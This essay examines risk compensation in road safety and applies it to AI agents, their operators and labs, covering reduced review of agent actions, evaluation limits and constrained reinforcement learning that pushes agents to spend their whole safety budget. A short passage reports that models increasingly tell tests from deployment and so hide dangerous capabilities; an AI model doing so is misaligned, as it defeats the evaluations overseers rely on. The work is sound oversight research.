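# Does a visible safety margin lead AI systems, their operators and AI labs to take more risk?

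## What a safety margin is and how to tell whether it is being used up

A safety margin is the distance between how risky a system is now and the most risk that its rules permit. Engineers build margins into bridges and nuclear reactors. Writers on road safety have argued since the 1930s about how drivers use their margins. The theory of risk compensation holds that people "use up" added safety, in James Hedlund's phrase, by taking more risks. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and then decide, partly on the results, how closely to watch them and what to let them do.

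Suppose a software company uses an AI model to write and run code, and its engineers read every action the model proposes before it is run. A new version of the model passes every safety test, so the team decides to read only half of the actions. What would make that a mistake?

Suppose the old model proposed 50 harmful actions in every million, and the engineers read every action and caught 80% of the harmful ones, so 10 got through. The new model proposes only 20. If the engineers still read everything, 4 get through. If they read half, they catch 8 and 12 get through, which is more than with the old model. The team could have cut its reading to 62.5% and still let through only 10, the same number as before.

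The answer changes if the engineers catch only one harmful action in ten. In that case, 45 got through with the old model and 18 get through with the new one. Dropping review altogether raises the 18 to only 20. So the decision depends on how much risk the reviews were removing and on whether the test results for the new model are accurate.

### Limits, slack and what the tests can show

Suppose the company's own rule allows 12 harmful actions per million to get through. The old model left a margin of 2, and the new model with full review leaves a margin of 8. If the engineers then read only about 81% of the actions, 7 harmful ones per million get through, so the team has used 3 of the 8 and has 5 left. This unused part is the slack, or headroom. If the team reads only half the actions, 12 harmful ones per million get through, which leaves no slack but still complies with the rule.

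The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls the term "safety margin" "fuzzy" because it covers two distances, one from a nuclear plant's performance to the regulatory limit and one from that limit to the point where a barrier fails. Operators may generally run as close to the limit as they like. The agency worried that power increases, longer plant lifetimes and accumulated design changes could reduce the original margins while the plant still met every requirement. Here, "safety margin" means the distance to the limit. For AI systems, people usually know much less about how far beyond the limit real harm begins.

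The measured margin, which is estimated from tests, can differ from the true margin. If the new model proposes 40 harmful actions per million and the tests missed half of them, reading half of its actions lets 24 per million through. That is twice what the rule allows, but the company would estimate 12.

A clean evaluation, meaning a safety test that found no failure or none above its threshold, can easily miss such errors. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean test actions therefore rule out only rates above roughly 3,000 per million, and the team would need about 150,000 to support a figure of 20 per million. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle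 *Challenger*, makes the same point about rockets, that when failures are very rare, a string of perfect flights gives only a rough upper limit on the failure rate.

The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Running more trials of the same kind does not solve this problem.

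### Agents, operators and labs

Three actors can respond to a margin, and it reaches each of them in a different form.

The agent is the AI system itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little to no human oversight. A language-model agent is a model that produces text and is connected to tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the examples of running code, managing files and completing tasks that span several applications. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more frequent. A margin can enter an agent's training as a number, such as a cap on the harm it may cause, or its instructions as a sentence, such as a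 statement that a filter will catch its errors. If behaviour closer to the cap earns more reward, training will tend to push the agent towards the cap, even without anything like complacency.

The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and decides what it is allowed to access. Operators also decide how much to monitor the agent, which means watching what it does and stepping in when something looks wrong. They learn about the safety margin from test reports and from months in which nothing bad happened.

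The lab builds the model, runs safety evaluations on it, and decides whether to release it. These evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous and whether it tends to. Many labs have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. Seven include an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. An underestimate would make the measured safety margin larger than the true one.

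Unlike AI systems and their operators, a lab often writes the limit, runs the test and makes the decision. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Whoever controls the limit can also gain margin by moving it. Feynman found an example in the space shuttle's main engines. The regulator's convention for aircraft engines counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. The engines' defenders proposed counting only blades that had broken through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

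### The compensation share

To measure how much of a safety gain changed behaviour cancels, compare the fall in risk that happened with the fall that would have happened had everyone carried on as before:

compensation share = 1 − (observed fall in risk ÷ fall expected if behaviour had not changed)

In the software company, risk was 10 and was expected to fall to 4, a fall of 6. If it falls only to 7, the observed fall is 3 and the share is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If it rises to 12, the observed fall is −2 and the share is 1 − (−2)/6 = 1.33.

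| Actions the engineers read | Harmful actions that get through, per million | Observed fall from 10 | Compensation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| about 81% | 7 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 62.5% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | −2 | 1.33 |

A value of 0 means that the whole safety gain remains. A value of 1 means that it is gone, which the theory of risk homeostasis predicts will eventually happen. Above 1, the safety measure has increased the overall risk, and below 0, people have become more careful than they were before it.

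The formula is a rearrangement of one from traffic research. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) writes the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change that engineers expected, where *f* is the feedback from road users' behaviour. The compensation share is −*f*. The paper also reports an experiment by Evans and Herman that measured the use of a margin almost directly. Drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one, sometimes with their car's full acceleration and sometimes with it restricted. Full acceleration gave them 0.50 seconds more margin, and they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which is a compensation share of 0.74 measured in seconds of margin rather than crashes.

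A share of 0.5 still leaves the risk lower than before, at 7 rather than 10. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, stresses the same point about the economic version of the theory, in which drivers trade part of a safety gain for speed but will probably still end up safer than they began.

The share also doesn't identify causes. Science Serving Society objects to the name "risk compensation" because the term implies a mechanism when researchers have observed only an outcome. The objection has merit because the denominator is a forecast, which can be wrong. Suppose the new model proposes 35 harmful actions per million instead of the 20 that the tests suggested. Engineers who keep reading everything will let 7 through, and the formula will give 0.5 even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

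### Spending a margin, misjudging it and ignoring it

Three quite different things can therefore look the same from outside.

An actor may use a margin as its designers intended. If the people who wrote the limit of 12 meant that anything up to 12 is acceptable, an actor can properly run at 11 to get more work done. But some margins are reserves. Feynman explained that a bridge built to bear three times its expected load has the extra strength for unforeseen loads and flaws in the material. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency likewise counts room for insufficient knowledge as part of a reactor's design margin. An operator who uses up such a reserve in ordinary operation loses that protection, even if the structure holds.

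If a team reads fewer of an agent's actions, that is only weak evidence that it is using up its safety margin. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a change in August 2026 that made an automated classifier, instead of the user, approve most of its coding agent's individual actions by default. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier had caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, so the checking may well be stricter even though people read less. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users had already been moving towards automatic approval, but were also interrupting the agent more often when something seemed unusual, which a count of approvals alone would not show.

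An actor may also use more margin than exists because someone measured it wrongly. *Challenger* broke up after the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets, failed. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the seals were behaving in a way nobody understood, and the next flight could produce three times as much. The true margin was therefore unknown. Barkett and colleagues see the same inference in AI development when a model passes its evaluations and causes no incident after release, and people take this as validation of both the model and the tests. They argue by analogy with three well-documented disasters, which shows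 how such reasoning can go wrong but not how often it does.

Finally, an actor may take risks for reasons unrelated to the margin. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even in the condition with the highest private risk, because it was faster and paid more. Commercial pressure can likewise lead a company to take risks even when its tests look bad. Such pressure can also be present alongside a false margin. NASA had both a launch schedule that had already slipped several times and a reassuring figure for its seals, and it is hard to tell from the record how much each contributed to the decision to launch.

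### The counterfactual test

A safety margin causes an actor to take more risk only if the actor would have behaved differently had the margin been smaller or had nobody seen it. If the actor would have behaved the same way, the margin doesn't explain the risk, however much of it has been used up. If the margin did change the actor's behavior, comparing the measured margin with the true one shows whether the actor really had that much room. The effect can also be reversed, with a smaller margin leading to more risk.

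The clean test result led the software team to halve its reviews if the team would have kept full review after a single failure, but not if it had scheduled the cut before the tests ran. Some cases stay ambiguous even with good data. In Anthropic's study, human reviewers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Tiredness could explain this, but a long run of harmless requests may also have persuaded the reviewers that they had little to fear. In that case, their belief in a safety margin would have contributed to the decline.

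Experimenters can vary the size of a safety margin or its visibility. Evans and Herman changed the size of the margin and kept the drivers the same. Vrolix reports Hedlund's rule of thumb that road users are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure they do not easily notice. Science Serving Society gives the example of protective beams inside car doors, where the feedback must be close to zero. Such comparisons are easy to run with language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) poses the same risky choice with and without a statement that a new rule has reduced the risk. Experimenters can also run an agent in training through the same task under a looser and a tighter cap.

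It is harder to tell whether labs are using up a safety margin than whether AI systems or operators are, because nobody can release the same model twice, once with the reassuring test result and once without it. The evidence about labs is therefore indirect, such as what a lab had committed to before the results came in, or what it did when a result was worse than it had hoped.

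## Risk compensation in people: the theory and the evidence

Gibson and Crooks wrote in 1938 that better brakes will not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn how much sooner their cars stop and leave correspondingly less room. In 1949 Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be some tendency of this kind, but he saw no reason why it should exactly cancel the benefit of a safety measure. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans quotes both passages at the start of *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a chapter of his 1991 book *Traffic Safety and the Driver* that the website Science Serving Society reproduces. Most researchers accept that drivers respond to some safety measures, but they still disagree about how much of the benefit this response cancels and whether some general law makes it cancel all of it.

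Economists call this the offset hypothesis and have also looked for it outside road safety. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) mention people who watch an infant less closely in a bath seat meant to prevent drowning, and people who leave childproof caps off medicine bottles. The caps are a doubtful example, since people may leave them off because they are hard to open rather than because they feel safer.

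### Safety as something to trade

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, asked how US drivers had responded to the car safety rules of the 1960s. In his economic model, as Vrolix describes it, drivers want to survive but also want "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and an earlier arrival. More intensity raises their chance of death. A padded dashboard makes that increase smaller, so drivers speed up, just as people usually buy more of a good when its price falls. The extra speed cancels part of the protection.

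The driver's risk can be written as *p* × *i*, where *i* is intensity and *p* is the danger per unit of intensity. If *p* is 10 and *i* is 1, the risk is 10. A device that halves *p* would cut the risk to 5 if intensity stayed the same. If the driver raises intensity by 20%, the risk is 6 and the compensation share is 0.2. If the driver raises it by 50%, the risk is 7.5 and the share is 0.5. Doubling intensity brings the risk back to 10, and raising it further leaves the driver in more danger than before the device.

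Peltzman's model allows all of these outcomes, because the size of the response depends on how much drivers want to go faster, and the model does not specify that.

Evans doubts that drivers make such trades. He finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. rather than 1:45, and he cites a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants were just driving around to keep cool. These examples seem to count more against time-saving as the motive than against the model, which requires only that people drive somewhat harder when doing so becomes less dangerous.

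### A target level of risk

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) made the much stronger claim that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. He called this the target level of risk.

The mechanism works like a thermostat. A driver estimates the present risk and compares it with the target. If the risk seems lower than the target, the driver speeds up, follows more closely or pays less attention, and if it seems higher, the driver does the reverse. Everyone's actions together produce the accident rate, which later affects how dangerous people believe the roads to be. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor explain in *Risk homeostasis theory* that the target depends on the costs and benefits of driving cautiously and those of driving dangerously.

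In the notation above, Wilde's driver adjusts *i* until *p* × *i* equals a target *T*, so intensity settles at *T*/*p*. If a device halves *p*, intensity doubles and the risk returns to *T*. Only Wilde's theory predicts this full offset, because its target does not depend on brakes or dashboards. Peltzman's driver also settles at some level of risk, but that level results from trading safety against the benefits of intensity, and it changes when the terms of that trade change.

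Two features of the theory make it harder to test than this suggests. First, drivers compare their target with *perceived* risk, so a measure that feels more protective than it is can push the true risk above the target, and drivers may not respond to a measure they haven't noticed until they learn that the accident rate has fallen. Second, the theory applies to whole populations. According to Hoyes and colleagues, people can restore their target by driving differently, changing to another form of transport or staying at home. A study of one stretch of road could miss the last two.

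If Wilde is right, most safety engineering is futile in the long run, and only measures that change what people want have a lasting effect. Vrolix lists four that Wilde proposed: rewarding safe behaviour, rewarding a crash-free record, punishing unsafe behaviour and punishing crashes.

### Peltzman's figures

Peltzman found that riskier driving had offset the full benefit of new car safety rules. His theory did not require the offset to be full, though his name has become attached to the idea that safety rules achieve nothing. He used US accident records from 1947 to 1972 to project how many people would have died without the new rules, and actual deaths were no lower. Fewer of the dead were car occupants and more were pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased.

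Peltzman's result has not held up well. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cited other research finding that belts and safer car designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, ran a similar analysis on data up to 1981, with extra controls such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some offsetting, but the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Each result depends on a forecast of deaths without the rules, and a modest change in that forecast can turn full offset into almost no offset.

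### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes offer a better test because researchers could decide who got them. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without the system. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observed driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. Vrolix adds that the cabs were the same make and otherwise identical.

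The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often got into situations where someone had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. In a further year of records, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

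The accident count is weaker evidence for full offset than it looks. Evans cites a German forecast that anti-lock brakes on every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. A study needs roughly 1,400 crashes in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10% fall, and a taxi fleet is unlikely to have that many severe ones. Evans also notes that the crashes the brakes seemed to induce were milder than those they prevented, so total harm probably fell. The compensation share may therefore have been about 1 for crashes and below 1 for harm.

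The behavioural findings are more convincing. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated. For example, drivers paid less attention because they felt safer, and they overestimated how much the brakes protected them in certain conditions. This overestimate is a misjudged margin, because drivers on ice relied on protection they did not have.

An experiment in Canada came closer to isolating the effect of *seeing* a margin. Researchers showed some of the 81 test drivers how much extra control anti-lock brakes provide. Those drivers then took a curve faster, accelerated faster and braked harder than the drivers who had not seen this.

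Comparisons of ordinary cars also suggest risk compensation but are harder to interpret. In Oslo, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. In five American states, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind may not reflect any change in behaviour, since a car that stops sooner is easier to run into. But on dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car in front of them, which better braking cannot explain. Drivers who bought anti-lock brakes may have differed from other drivers to begin with, a problem the Munich study avoided by assigning cabs at random.

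Drivers can also use up a safety margin without driving faster. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In one simulator study in Vrolix's review, drivers who used it chose the same speeds and distances as drivers who did not, but when the system failed, four of the twelve hit the car in front. On a test track, drivers using the system responded in time to brake lights ahead about a third less often. The first study would have found no compensation if it had measured only speed.

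### Seat belts

A seat belt reduces the harm from a crash without making a crash less likely. It doesn't change how the car handles, and the driver gets no feedback from it on an ordinary day. Evans puts the compensation share for belt laws between about −0.2 and 0.1, because deaths fell by about as much as engineers had calculated once they allowed for who had started wearing belts. He thinks belts may, if anything, make drivers slightly more careful, because fastening one reminds them that crashes happen. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless, 2002), a published debate, includes observations from Newfoundland, where drivers took no more risks after a belt law than before it.

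The evidence is less clear for people outside the car. After Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and by 13.4% among cyclists. The statisticians who estimated these figures did not attribute the increases to the law. A study of belt laws in all fifty US states found about 8% fewer deaths among car occupants. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another offence, it also found 8.7% more deaths among pedestrians and 14.3% more among cyclists. This is somewhat puzzling if belts made drivers reckless, because weaker enforcement should have led fewer drivers to wear them.

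If the rises are real, they matter more than their size suggests. A belted driver who speeds up loses part of the safety the belt added, but a pedestrian faces more danger without any benefit from the belt. A compensation share calculated for drivers alone would leave out this added danger to pedestrians.

Small experiments have found that some people drive faster when they put on a seat belt. People who drove a go-cart without a belt went faster after putting one on. On a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands, drivers who did not normally wear belts sped up when the researcher made them wear one. The belt was new and noticeable to these people, which may be why they responded and the average driver did not.

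The economists Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most of this literature cannot settle whether drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risk. They object that police records cover only trips that ended in a crash, so researchers never see the crashes that a safer car or a more careful driver avoided. They also object that drivers in simulators and on test tracks don't face the physical and financial risks that shape real driving. They have more faith in aggregate data, such as death rates before and after a policy, but these data can answer only a narrow set of questions. Their criticism weakens many findings of offsetting, as well as confident claims that there is none.

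### Racing drivers, a change of sides and a simulator

Racing drivers gain a great deal from going slightly faster, so they should compensate more than commuters. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, supports this. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and from 1963 to 1973 the safety changes left driver casualties about the same on average, a compensation share of about 1. The response was larger when the study considered only changes in the chance that a crash would kill the driver. Ordinary motorists seem to react very little to that kind of protection. Death is a remote prospect for them, whereas Evans calculates that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at about 1,400 times the average motorist's rate per mile.

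Wilde's favourite example is the reverse case, in which people take more care because they perceive more danger. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, people expected more accidents. Deaths and injuries instead fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Iceland also saw a large drop when it changed sides. In Wilde's account, drivers greatly overestimated the risk, slowed down until it felt acceptable, and relaxed as they learned that the new side was no more dangerous than the old one.

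The rate would return to its old level if risk-taking worked like a thermostat, but also if people were careful during an unfamiliar and heavily publicised event and then went back to their habits. The Swedish case is fairly good evidence that perceived danger changes driving. It does not test whether a lasting improvement in safety produces a lasting response, which is the claim that separates Wilde from Peltzman.

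Hoyes and colleagues tried to produce the effect in a driving simulator. Seventy people each drove twice, for about ten minutes. The cars ahead moved at 20 to 30 miles an hour in one drive and 30 to 40 in the other, while oncoming traffic kept the same speed, so overtaking the faster cars left less room for error. There were fewer collisions in the drive with the faster cars, though there should have been more if people had driven the same way in both. Participants also pulled out less often in that drive when they could see an oncoming car. The researchers describe this as overcompensation and as the clearest support for homeostasis so far.

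Participants also drove faster and followed more closely in the riskier condition, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A simpler explanation for the fall in collisions is that a driver behind a faster car has less reason to overtake. Hoyes and colleagues reply that people in their simulator still try to overtake at those speeds, and the total number of overtakes did not differ significantly. But their direct evidence that the second drive felt more dangerous came from interviews with two pilot participants. The experiment is decent evidence that people adjust quickly to a hazard they can see, but it provides little evidence about a target level of risk, which nobody measured.

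### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic review of whether helmets make cyclists reckless, as opponents of helmet laws often argue. Eighteen studies did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In many of the studies, cyclists with helmets rode more safely than those without.

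That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because careful people are more likely to buy helmets. A cautious cyclist could ride a little faster with a helmet and still be more careful than a cyclist who never wears one. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of meta-analyses, describes one attempt to allow for possible risk compensation when estimating how much helmets protect cyclists. The estimate barely changed. According to the review, the direction of any behavioural effect is still unclear, but the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any such effect.

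Some individual results do point to compensation. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, cites research in which men cycled faster with a helmet and women did not. An average over all cyclists could hide such a response.

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and told them only about the eye tracker. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task, although it gave them no protection in that task. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously activated the idea of safety. Neither Peltzman's theory nor Wilde's predicts this result, because the helmet changed neither the expected harm from taking a risk nor the danger that anyone faced. If the effect is real, the mere appearance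 of protection can change behaviour, but one laboratory result is weak evidence against the eighteen studies.

### The dispute over homeostasis

Evans thinks the evidence refuted Wilde's theory long ago. If drivers restored a fixed level of risk, compensation shares would cluster around 1, and they do not. Studded tyres led Swedish drivers to take a bend faster, but they were still less likely to skid than drivers on ordinary tyres, so the share was below 1. In a five-year American study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones, after allowing for how many people used each kind, so the share was above 1. Evans also points out that US road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988.

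Robertson and Pless add that car occupant deaths per distance travelled fell by nearly two thirds in the United States between 1964 and 1990, and they attribute 90% of the fall to changes in vehicles. They also doubt that anyone could keep such a risk constant, because serious crashes are too rare for a driver to learn the rate from experience, and the popularity of lotteries suggests that people judge small probabilities badly.

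Wilde replies that deaths per mile are the wrong measure because people who feel safer may also drive further. He counts deaths per head of population instead, and saw no clear trend in that rate in the United States between 1927 and 1987, while deaths per mile fell about ninefold. His critics answer that deaths per head fell by about a quarter between 1966 and 1987, when the new safety rules took effect.

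The theory can explain even this, because people's target level of risk may have fallen. Critics object to this flexibility. The traffic researcher Rune Elvik, cited by Vrolix, complains that Wilde explains neither how people set their target nor how anyone could measure it. Without a separate measurement of the target, a lasting fall in deaths can always be attributed to a lower target, and a temporary fall to slow feedback. Hoyes and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, concede that it implies only that "in the short term anything can happen", so they could have reconciled any result of their experiment with it.

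Wilde did try to tie the target level of risk to something observable. *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* (Wilde, 1994) reports that road deaths per head in seven countries rose and fell with the economy, and argues that people accept more risk when driving brings them more economic benefit. This is his best answer, because researchers can measure an economy without looking at crashes. But a recession also changes how much people drive and which people are on the road, so deaths could follow the economy even if nobody had a target level of risk.

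The strong theory therefore either fails as a general law or predicts very little. The weaker claim, that people sometimes offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk, still stands, and the useful question is when they do.

### Hedlund's four conditions

Vrolix summarises four conditions that Hedlund proposed for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. People must be able to notice the measure, and it must affect them, by making the task easier or by making them feel safer. They must also have a motive to change their behaviour, such as saving time, and enough control to change it. If any of these conditions is missing, Hedlund expects little or no compensation. The pattern on the roads fits reasonably well. Brakes meet all four conditions, while a hidden beam in a car door fails the first because drivers can't notice it.

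Hedlund wrote about people and injuries, so his conditions may not carry over to software or companies. They do yield predictions that experiments or records could contradict.

| Condition | AI agent | Operator | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A safety filter changes behaviour only if the prompt mentions it or training reveals its effects | A team that never sees the clean test report keeps its old level of review | A test result that decision-makers never see has no influence on the release |
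| Effect | A filter that alters neither the agent's reward nor its chance of finishing the task makes no difference | A safer model leads to less review only where review was a burden or the team was worried | A good result matters only if a bad one would have delayed or restricted the release |
| Motivation | If riskier actions earn no extra reward, training does not push the agent towards its limit | Teams that are behind schedule cut review the most | Labs with close competitors use up more of their margin |
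| Control | An agent that can take only a few fixed actions has little room to compensate | A compulsory review quota keeps the number of reviews steady | A lab that needs outside approval uses less of its margin than one that sets its own limit |

The prediction about quotas needs a qualification, because a company can require its engineers to read every action but cannot easily make them read with the same care. The Munich taxi drivers compensated partly by paying less attention. Experimenters testing the prediction should therefore plant harmful actions and count how many the engineers catch.

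A lab that sets its own limit and gains from an early release seems to meet all four conditions more fully than a driver does. But a lab consists of many people who want different things, and some have the job of resisting pressure to use up a margin.

If operators behave like drivers, a filter that blocks an agent's mistakes every day should lead them to relax their monitoring more than backups that let them restore deleted files do, even when both prevent the same amount of damage. The filter resembles better brakes because operators keep seeing it work, while the backups resemble a seat belt because they matter only after something has gone wrong.

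## How a trained agent uses a safety budget

Engineers specify a target level of risk for some AI agents, whereas Wilde's critics complained that nobody could measure a driver's target. In constrained reinforcement learning, engineers train an agent to maximise its reward while keeping a measured quantity, such as the number of times a robot touches a hazard, under a limit. This limit is the agent's safety budget.

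Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the problem in its standard form:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. J(π) is the policy's average total reward, J_C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the limit. Many versions give later rewards and costs less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.

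The objective gives no credit for staying below the limit. If the limit is 25, a policy with a cost of 5 and one with a cost of 25 both satisfy it, and the objective ranks them only by reward.

### When the best policy uses the whole budget

Suppose a task lasts 100 steps. At each step the agent can take a safe action, which earns 1 point and uses none of the safety budget, or a fast action, which earns 3 points and uses 1 unit of the budget. An agent that takes *k* fast actions earns 100 + 2*k* points and uses *k* units. With a limit of 25 units, the best policy takes 25 fast actions and earns 150 points. With a limit of 40, it takes 40 and earns 180. With no limit, it takes 100 and earns 300.

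The agent with the looser limit takes 15 additional risky actions because they bring more reward. The actions are no safer under the looser limit, and the agent doesn't need to feel protected to take them. As long as taking more risk increases reward, the best policy will use the whole budget.

Each extra unit of budget is worth 2 here, because it turns one safe action into a fast one. Economists call this the shadow price of the limit. A rule known as complementary slackness connects the price to the slack:

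λ × (d − J_C) = 0

where λ is the shadow price. At the best policy, at least one of the two factors is zero. If the agent has slack left over, the price is zero, so a slightly larger budget would earn it nothing. If the price is above zero, there is no slack.

The best policy therefore leaves part of the budget unused when taking more risk would not increase its reward. Suppose the fast action is available on only 30 of the 100 steps. With a limit of 25, the best policy still earns 150 and uses all 25 units. With a limit of 40, it takes all 30 fast actions, earns 160 and leaves 10 units unused. Raising the limit to 50 does not change its actions or its reward.

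Suppose that fast actions are available on every step again, and engineers halve the cost of each one to 0.5 but keep the limit at 25. If the agent behaved as before, its total cost would fall from 25 to 12.5. But the best policy now takes 50 fast actions, so the total stays at 25 and the compensation share is 1. This is the full offset that Wilde predicted for drivers. If only 30 fast actions are available, the agent takes all of them, for a total cost of 15. The total then falls by 10 instead of 12.5, and the share is 0.2. To be sure of keeping the whole gain, engineers must also lower the limit to 12.5.

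All of this applies to measured harm, so an agent that seems to be exactly at its limit may be well over it if the engineers' counter misses some harm.

### How training puts a price on risk

Training usually has to find the best policy by trial and error. A common method subtracts a charge for cost from the reward, so that the agent maximises J − λJ_C. Here λ is the penalty weight, and it changes after each round of training:

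λ becomes max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η determines how fast the weight moves. Cost above the limit raises the weight, and slack lowers it.

In the 100-step task, a weight of 2 makes a fast action worth 3 − 2 = 1, the same as a safe one. Suppose η is 0.012 and the latest policy uses 15 units of its safety budget of 25. The 10 unused units lower the weight by 0.012 × 10 = 0.12, to 1.88. A fast action is now worth 1.12, more than a safe one, so training makes fast actions more frequent.

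If the slack lasts, the weight reaches zero, and cost then has no effect on training until it exceeds the limit. That is the right outcome when only 30 fast actions are available and the limit is 40. It is more worrying when the measured cost is a poor guide to real harm, because training does not penalize anything the agent does while the measured cost is below the limit.

The weight may also fail to settle. If an agent recomputes its best policy after every change in the weight, it will take only fast actions when the weight is below 2 and only safe ones when the weight is above 2.

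| Round | Penalty weight | Cost of the agent's policy | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 100 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

The weight then returns to 1.8 and the cycle repeats. The average cost is exactly 25, but one round in four has a cost of four times the limit. Real training changes the policy gradually, which smooths the swings but does not necessarily remove them.

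### The limit as a setpoint

In most of the tasks they tried, Stooke and colleagues found either such swings or costs that rose past the limit and were slow to return. The tasks came from Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost for touching hazards, which often lie in the way. Platt and Barr had already shown in 1988 that this kind of method tends to oscillate. Stooke and colleagues added a way to treat constrained reinforcement learning as a control problem. The limit is a setpoint, like the temperature set on a thermostat, and the penalty weight is the control that keeps cost near it.

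The ordinary rule adds up past gaps between cost and the limit, which engineers call integral control, a method known to overshoot. The weight rises as long as cost exceeds the limit, so it is highest just when cost has come back down to the limit, and cost then falls well below it. This slack lowers the weight until cost climbs back to the limit. The weight is then at its lowest, so cost overshoots again.

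Their remedy, PID control, adds two terms to the weight. A proportional term responds immediately to the current gap, and a derivative term responds to how fast cost is rising. With a simulated four-legged robot and cost limits from 50 to 200, the proportional term damped the swings while the robot still earned good rewards. Raising the step size could also remove the swings, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term could slow a rise in cost before the cost reached the limit, which the ordinary rule cannot do.

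Agents trained without a limit exceeded every limit used in these experiments and earned more reward, so the limits did constrain the agents trained with them.

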